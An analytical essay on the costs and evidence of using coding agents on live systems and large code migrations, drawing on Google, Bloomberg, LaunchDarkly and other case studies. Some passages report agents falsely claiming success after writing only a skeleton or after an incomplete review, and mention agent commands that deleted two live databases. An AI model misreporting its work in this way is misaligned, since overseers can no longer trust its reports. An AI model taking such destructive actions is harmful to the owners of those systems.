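If an agent saves $400 on a change to an online shop, whether it is worth using depends on how much it raises the chance of a failure and what that failure would cost. If the shop is live and a failure would cost $200,000, the agent must raise the chance by less than 0.2 percentage points (400 ÷ 200,000). If the shop has not opened and a failure would cost $200, the agent is worth using even if failure is certain.

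Suppose the agent's chance of causing a failure is one percentage point higher than an engineer's in both shops:

| | Unopened shop | Live shop |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from using the agent | $400 | $400 |
| Cost of a failure | $200 | $200,000 |
| Average extra loss from failures | $2 | $2,000 |
| Average result of using the agent | Gain of $398 | Loss of $1,600 |

A sensible company would automate building new products but not modifying large live systems. So if few companies let agents change their live systems unsupervised, that alone doesn't show that agents are worse at that work.

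The company also has to find out how often the agent fails. It would need to see about 1,500 changes in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.2%, since 0.998^1,500 is about 5%. Showing that the agent's rate is within 0.2 points of an engineer's would take many more changes if engineers sometimes fail too. Work on the unopened shop can start without this evidence.

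Teams can change this calculation by limiting the damage from a failure. If a staged release confines a fault to 5% of the shop's customers, a failure might cost $10,000 instead of $200,000. The acceptable extra chance of failure rises from 0.2% to 4%, and the same agent now saves the live shop an average of $300 per change. A staged release can't contain some faults, such as corrupted records in a shared database.

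The same calculation would favour agents on live systems if they became more reliable than engineers. An agent that was 0.1 percentage points less likely to cause a failure would save the live shop $200 in losses, on top of the $400. It would save the unopened shop only 20 cents in losses.

### When agents do the reviewing too

All of these limits depend on the other stages staying as slow as they are now, but companies are automating review and testing too. Meta's automatic reviewer has already approved and merged hundreds of thousands of changes, and in the GitHub study, agents working alone increased pull requests more than commits. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards the later stages and that the gap between code written and software released may narrow.

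Suppose review and testing take four of the seven non-coding days in the ten-day change. If agents make this work four times faster, it takes one day. With coding at 0.6 days and the other three days unchanged, the change takes 4.6 days, a speedup of about 2.2 instead of 1.32. The upper limit on the speedup rises from 1.43 to 3.33.

Some evidence suggests that a whole organisation can speed up, at least in research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is helping Anthropic develop its models faster. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though this estimate is tentative. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration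 over the next year.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Research also differs from running a shop, because a failed experiment mostly wastes computing time. Still, the result counts against assuming that the stages around coding will always limit an organisation's speedup to 1.43 times.

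Automatic review will help less where the reviewer and the author lack the same information. An agent with no information about the shop's goodwill discounts can't flag another agent's change that breaks them. Demirer makes a similar exception, telling MIT Sloan that AI tools can clear a bottleneck as long as it doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Much of the review on old systems depends on such knowledge.

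Other delays come from outside the team. A canary that needs 39 minutes of traffic to detect a fault still needs 39 minutes if an agent is watching it, and the team renaming the price column must wait a month to see whether the finance program still reads the old one. A team can often work on other changes in the meantime, so these waits delay each change more than they reduce the number of changes the team delivers. The exception is when changes must go through one after another, as on a service that can run only one canary at a time.

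## What makes an existing system easier for an agent to change

Changing an existing system should in some ways be easier for an agent than starting in an empty folder, because the system may already have plenty of tests to run and code to imitate. Whether it is easier depends a good deal on the system. If a codebase has few tests and nobody has written down its rules, an agent's failures there partly reflect the state of the codebase, which the team can improve without waiting for a better model.

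Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, describe two large migrations that used Claude models. A migration moves code from one tool, library or format to another and normally leaves what the program does unchanged. One campaign moved C++ projects to a new build system, the software that turns source code into a working program. The other changed how Python programs are packaged with the libraries they need. The results, at least two months after each pull request opened, were:

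| | C++ build system | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before the pull request | Build and unit tests | Packaging and a basic start-up check |
| Main model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

The C++ campaign did much better than the Python one, even though it used the weaker model. Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the checks. The owners of a C++ project received a change that had already passed its tests, whereas a wrongly chosen Python library caused trouble only once the owners deployed the program. But the campaigns differed in other ways too. The C++ projects were more alike, a part-time engineer supported their reviews, and the model had less to do, because it only extracted facts from the old build files and fixed templates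 wrote the new ones.

### Tests, types and notes

Tests catch regressions only if they cover the behaviour that matters. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes changing ID numbers from 32 bits to 64. A signed 32-bit number can't go above 2,147,483,647, and some of Google's IDs were approaching that limit. A test that uses an ID of 5 passes whether or not the code can hold IDs above the limit, so the developers told the model to put IDs above ten billion into the tests as well as changing the code. Tests that were already failing blocked correct changes until the code's owners repaired the tests.

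Types catch a narrower kind of mistake, using one kind of value where another belongs. The ten-year-old shop could give list prices and prices paid separate types, so that the compiler rejects a refund function that mixes them up. That wouldn't protect the customer-service program, which reads the database directly. In an example from Ziftci and colleagues, an ID grows to 64 bits. The Java compiler rejects a line that stores the ID in a 32-bit variable, but accepts one that still looks for its first bit at position 31, although that bit is now at position 63.

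Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) add in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* that Google's IDs were hard to find because they were plain integers without their own type. None of these studies isolates how much types help.

Notes for agents, often in a file called AGENTS.md, are supposed to supply knowledge that the code doesn't contain, but the evidence for them is disappointing. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed such notes, and tested and explored more thoroughly, but didn't perform significantly better. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* mentions another 2026 study that reported efficiency gains but didn't control for how the notes reached the agent. Benchmark tasks probably rely little on unwritten knowledge, though. In the shop, one sentence about the goodwill discounts could help an agent more than pages of general advice.

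The evidence for worked examples is better. Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration from TensorFlow to JAX*, used Gemini 3 Pro to move YouTube's machine-learning models from one Google framework to another. They wrote a "playbook" based on two models that people had already migrated. When a planning agent divided the work into small steps, the playbook raised the average score on six other models from 59% to 78%. A single agent without the planner scored 36% with the playbook and 40% without it, a difference that could be chance. The extra 3,000 or so lines of guidance seemed to overwhelm the single agent, and it often reported success after writing only a skeleton. Another AI model scored the migrations against a checklist, so the scores measure completeness more than correctness.

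Consistent code should help for a similar reason, since Zhu and colleagues found that agents copy the conventions of the nearest files. Overall tidiness seems to matter less. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) paired each of six codebases with a tidier or messier version that behaved the same. Over 660 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the tidy versions and 92.1% on the messy ones. On tidy code it read about 7% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells code-quality tools, so a null result on the pass rate is more credible than a gain would have been.

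*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) found that messy code did cause weaker models to make more mistakes. Models were asked to tidy short competition programs without changing what the programs did. Qwen3-Coder broke 19% of the cleaner programs and 28% of the messier ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 13% and 16%, a difference that could be due to chance. Messy code may therefore already be less of a problem for better models. However, both of Trivedi and Schmitt's versions had working tests, so their result doesn't apply to code that is both messy and untested.

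### A copy to try changes on, and limits on the damage

Some facts about a live system aren't in its source code, but a realistic copy of the system can expose them before a release does. A copy of the shop's database would contain both "Anna10" and "ANNA10", provided that whoever removed the customers' personal details left the discount codes unchanged.

Bloomberg gave its Python pipeline production records instead of a full copy of the production system. The records showed which version of Python each program ran on and which libraries it loaded. If a library appeared in both the code and the records, the pipeline specified the version already in use. If it appeared only in the code, it might belong to a test or to a part nobody ran, so the pipeline left the version unspecified. Corchero and colleagues call these records essential, but they did not test the pipeline without them.

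A system spread over many repositories is harder to copy. Linkov says agents have become better at reading several repositories side by side, but somebody still has to download and configure them all before an agent can test the whole system. Merging Wisedocs' ten or so repositories into one made this easier.

Agents can still fail when they are able to run everything. *XStack* (2026), a benchmark from November, tested agents on migrating whole machine-learning projects. Each agent had the full source code and its own specialised processor to test on. Of 140 attempts, 30 passed in the first phase, and 44 passed after a second phase that clarified which experiment counted. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 12 of its 20 projects in the first phase.

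Narrow permissions are meant to prevent destructive commands, such as the ones that deleted two live databases. Bloomberg's Python agent had no network access and couldn't leave its repository. Nobody has measured how many accidents such limits prevent, and they can also hinder people. Owners at Bloomberg couldn't add their own corrections to the generated pull requests, so some closed them and started again. Owners later did the migration themselves in 34 of the 51 repositories where they had rejected the Python change, and in 14 of those they reused most of the generated code.

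Automatic release checks catch faults that appear only in live use. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google adapted about 30,000 software packages to run on Arm processors as well as the older x86 type. A system called CHAMP gradually moves each program onto Arm machines and compares its errors and crashes with those on x86. If the program does worse, CHAMP takes it off Arm, reports a bug and tries again after 30 days.

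In one large group of applications, 1.8% had to be rolled back during early testing, and fewer than 0.8% in the final phase. About 5% of owners refused to take part at first, but only 0.6% did as the project grew. Most of the changes added only a line or so to a configuration file, so the low rates are weak evidence about riskier edits.

### Why migrations suit agents

A migration usually involves many similar edits, and each can be checked against the old behaviour, so even a fairly unreliable model is useful. Suppose a model gets 70% of 1,000 edits right and the tests catch every mistake. People then have 300 edits left to make instead of 1,000. Engineers can also write a better instruction to prevent a recurring mistake in all the remaining files, whereas a one-off change has no such repetition to learn from.

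In Google's ID migration, an indexing tool found the code that used each ID, then the code that used that code, up to five links away. The model received a file, the suspect lines and a short instruction in English, and had three attempts. The pipeline threw out any attempt that changed only the spacing, didn't build or failed a test. A developer inspected the remaining changes and sent them to the code's owners.

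With this system, three developers migrated 39 kinds of ID in a year. An earlier migration of a single ID by hand had taken about two years. The model wrote 36% of the 595 changes alone and started another 38% that developers then corrected. Developers wrote the remaining 26% themselves. Google's other published results vary in what they count:

| Migration | Amount of work | What automation contributed | Time saved |
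|---|---|---|---|
| IDs from 32 to 64 bits | 595 changes | The model made 69% of the character edits | About 50%, by the developers' estimate |
| Old Java tests to a newer library | 5,359 files in three months | About 87% of the model's code went in unchanged | Not reported |
| Old Java date library to the standard one | Unfinished in January 2025 | Not reported | About 89% on small groups of files, by engineers' estimate |
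| TensorFlow to JAX | Two models timed | The system wrote a first version, which an expert repaired | 16 hours became 2, and 32 became 5 |
| x86 to Arm | 38,156 commits | Conventional tools made 84% of the commits | Not reported |

The time savings are the weakest figures here. Most are estimates by people who worked on the projects, and the JAX comparison covers only two models. These may well be the two models the playbook was based on, in which case the comparison would overstate how well the system performs. Many of the migrated models had also not been deployed, so subtle errors could still emerge.

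Rule-based scripts can handle very regular migrations without a language model. They made most of the Arm changes, and Bloomberg used a rule-based tool for 1,877 C++ projects that shared a standard layout. Models are most useful when the code varies too much for fixed rules but the same instructions and tests still apply. The irregular changes that remain are harder. When Christopher and colleagues undid 245 past Arm fixes and asked an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash to redo them, it succeeded on 30% of them.

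### Replacing an old component or modifying it

*Exorcism of the Haunted Codebase* (Harbaugh and Davis, 2026) describes how LaunchDarkly, which sells feature flags, decided to replace its most feared code, a 66,000-line interface that customers use to choose who sees which feature. The code had grown for more than twelve years, and one team had given up trying to change a menu in it. Two engineers who had worked at the company for about a decade set out to rewrite it with agents in six weeks, on a $10,000 budget for model use and without adding features.

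They had prepared the codebase over the previous year, adding notes for agents, quicker feedback and a tool that compares screens before and after a change. They still missed the deadline. After six weeks they had 36,000 lines of new code, most of it generated in less than two weeks. In week eight the company's staff were using the new version, but customers weren't yet. The code had reached 39,000 lines, and the models had cost about $7,000.

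Most of the delay came from finding out what the old interface did. When the engineers asked agents to list its behaviour, the agents said they had finished, then found more when asked to check. The plan grew from 22 phases to 34. Davis had hoped to let agents run most of the project alone, but went back to steering them through one phase at a time. If each engineer cost $4,000 a week, eight weeks of two engineers' time would come to $64,000, about nine times the $7,000 bill for the models.

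A replacement must reproduce everything users still need from the old component, while a modification must preserve only what it touches and whatever depends on that. Replacement is more attractive when the component has a clear boundary, the team expects to change it often, and both versions can run side by side. LaunchDarkly's interface met these conditions, and the team kept the new version behind a feature flag. Rewriting an interface also doesn't normally require converting stored records. Replacement is less attractive for larger systems. Corchero and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents' success rate fell from 91.3% on repositories with under 10,000 lines to 15.3% on those with over 50,000.

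Davis would now skip most of the written plans and use the old code as the specification. That would have saved work at LaunchDarkly, where the aim was to keep everything the same. In the shop, though, the new refund program would pay back €20 for a €15 mug, like the old one.

Wisedocs also chose to rebuild. Its new codebase matched the old pipeline within six months, and Linkov reports that some features that used to take months now take less than a week. This speedup is consistent with the old code having been the obstacle, but models improved over the same period and more developers joined in, so the tidier code can't account for all of it.

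Linkov also asks whether the company should have waited, since one part of the rebuild would now take about a fifth of the time. Suppose a clean-up costs $300,000 today and would cost $100,000 in a year. Waiting would cut the clean-up cost by $200,000, so it saves money overall only if the old system wastes less than about $17,000 a month during that year.

### How long the limit will last

In the 2026 talk, Linkov predicted that agents would handle substantial refactors consistently within about six months. Bloomberg's experience offers evidence for this view, since newer models made weeks of workarounds largely unnecessary. *XStack* provides a partial check on the prediction, reporting that Claude Opus 5 could migrate 12 of 20 whole projects by November, which is impressive but not yet consistent.

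Anthropic runs a service that people use around the clock, and it reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, 2026). This is striking evidence that agents can already work on live software and write code fit for production.

Authorship doesn't show who specified, reviewed and released the changes. Infobae reports that Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work. The total may also include experiments and internal tools that customers never use. In Google's ID migration, the model made 69% of the edits, but people chose the IDs, inspected every change and slowly rolled out the two largest migrations. The share also depends on the unit of measurement. In the Arm migration, conventional tools made 84% of the commits but changed only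 14% of the lines, and neither figure shows that the tools planned the project.

Several people with direct experience expect human work to remain important. Davis calls human steering "a force multiplier" and says that agents still don't make enough good decisions alone. Nikolov and colleagues reported in 2025 that code review and release still needed people and could quickly become bottlenecks. Corchero and colleagues argue that how far automation can go depends on how soon a check can catch a mistake. Beckett makes a similar argument about live databases, and it still applies to more capable models.

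But that limit can move. Code owners at Google stopped refusing Arm changes as they came to trust the automatic checks, and in the final phase central approval replaced their individual approvals. Agents can also write many of the missing tests, which Davis says has made long-postponed improvements easier to carry out. The lasting limit is probably narrower than either side's headline claim implies, covering only changes whose effects take weeks to appear or that depend on an agreement with another team. Anthropic's 90% doesn't show how many such changes Claude made, or how many went live without a person deciding to release them.
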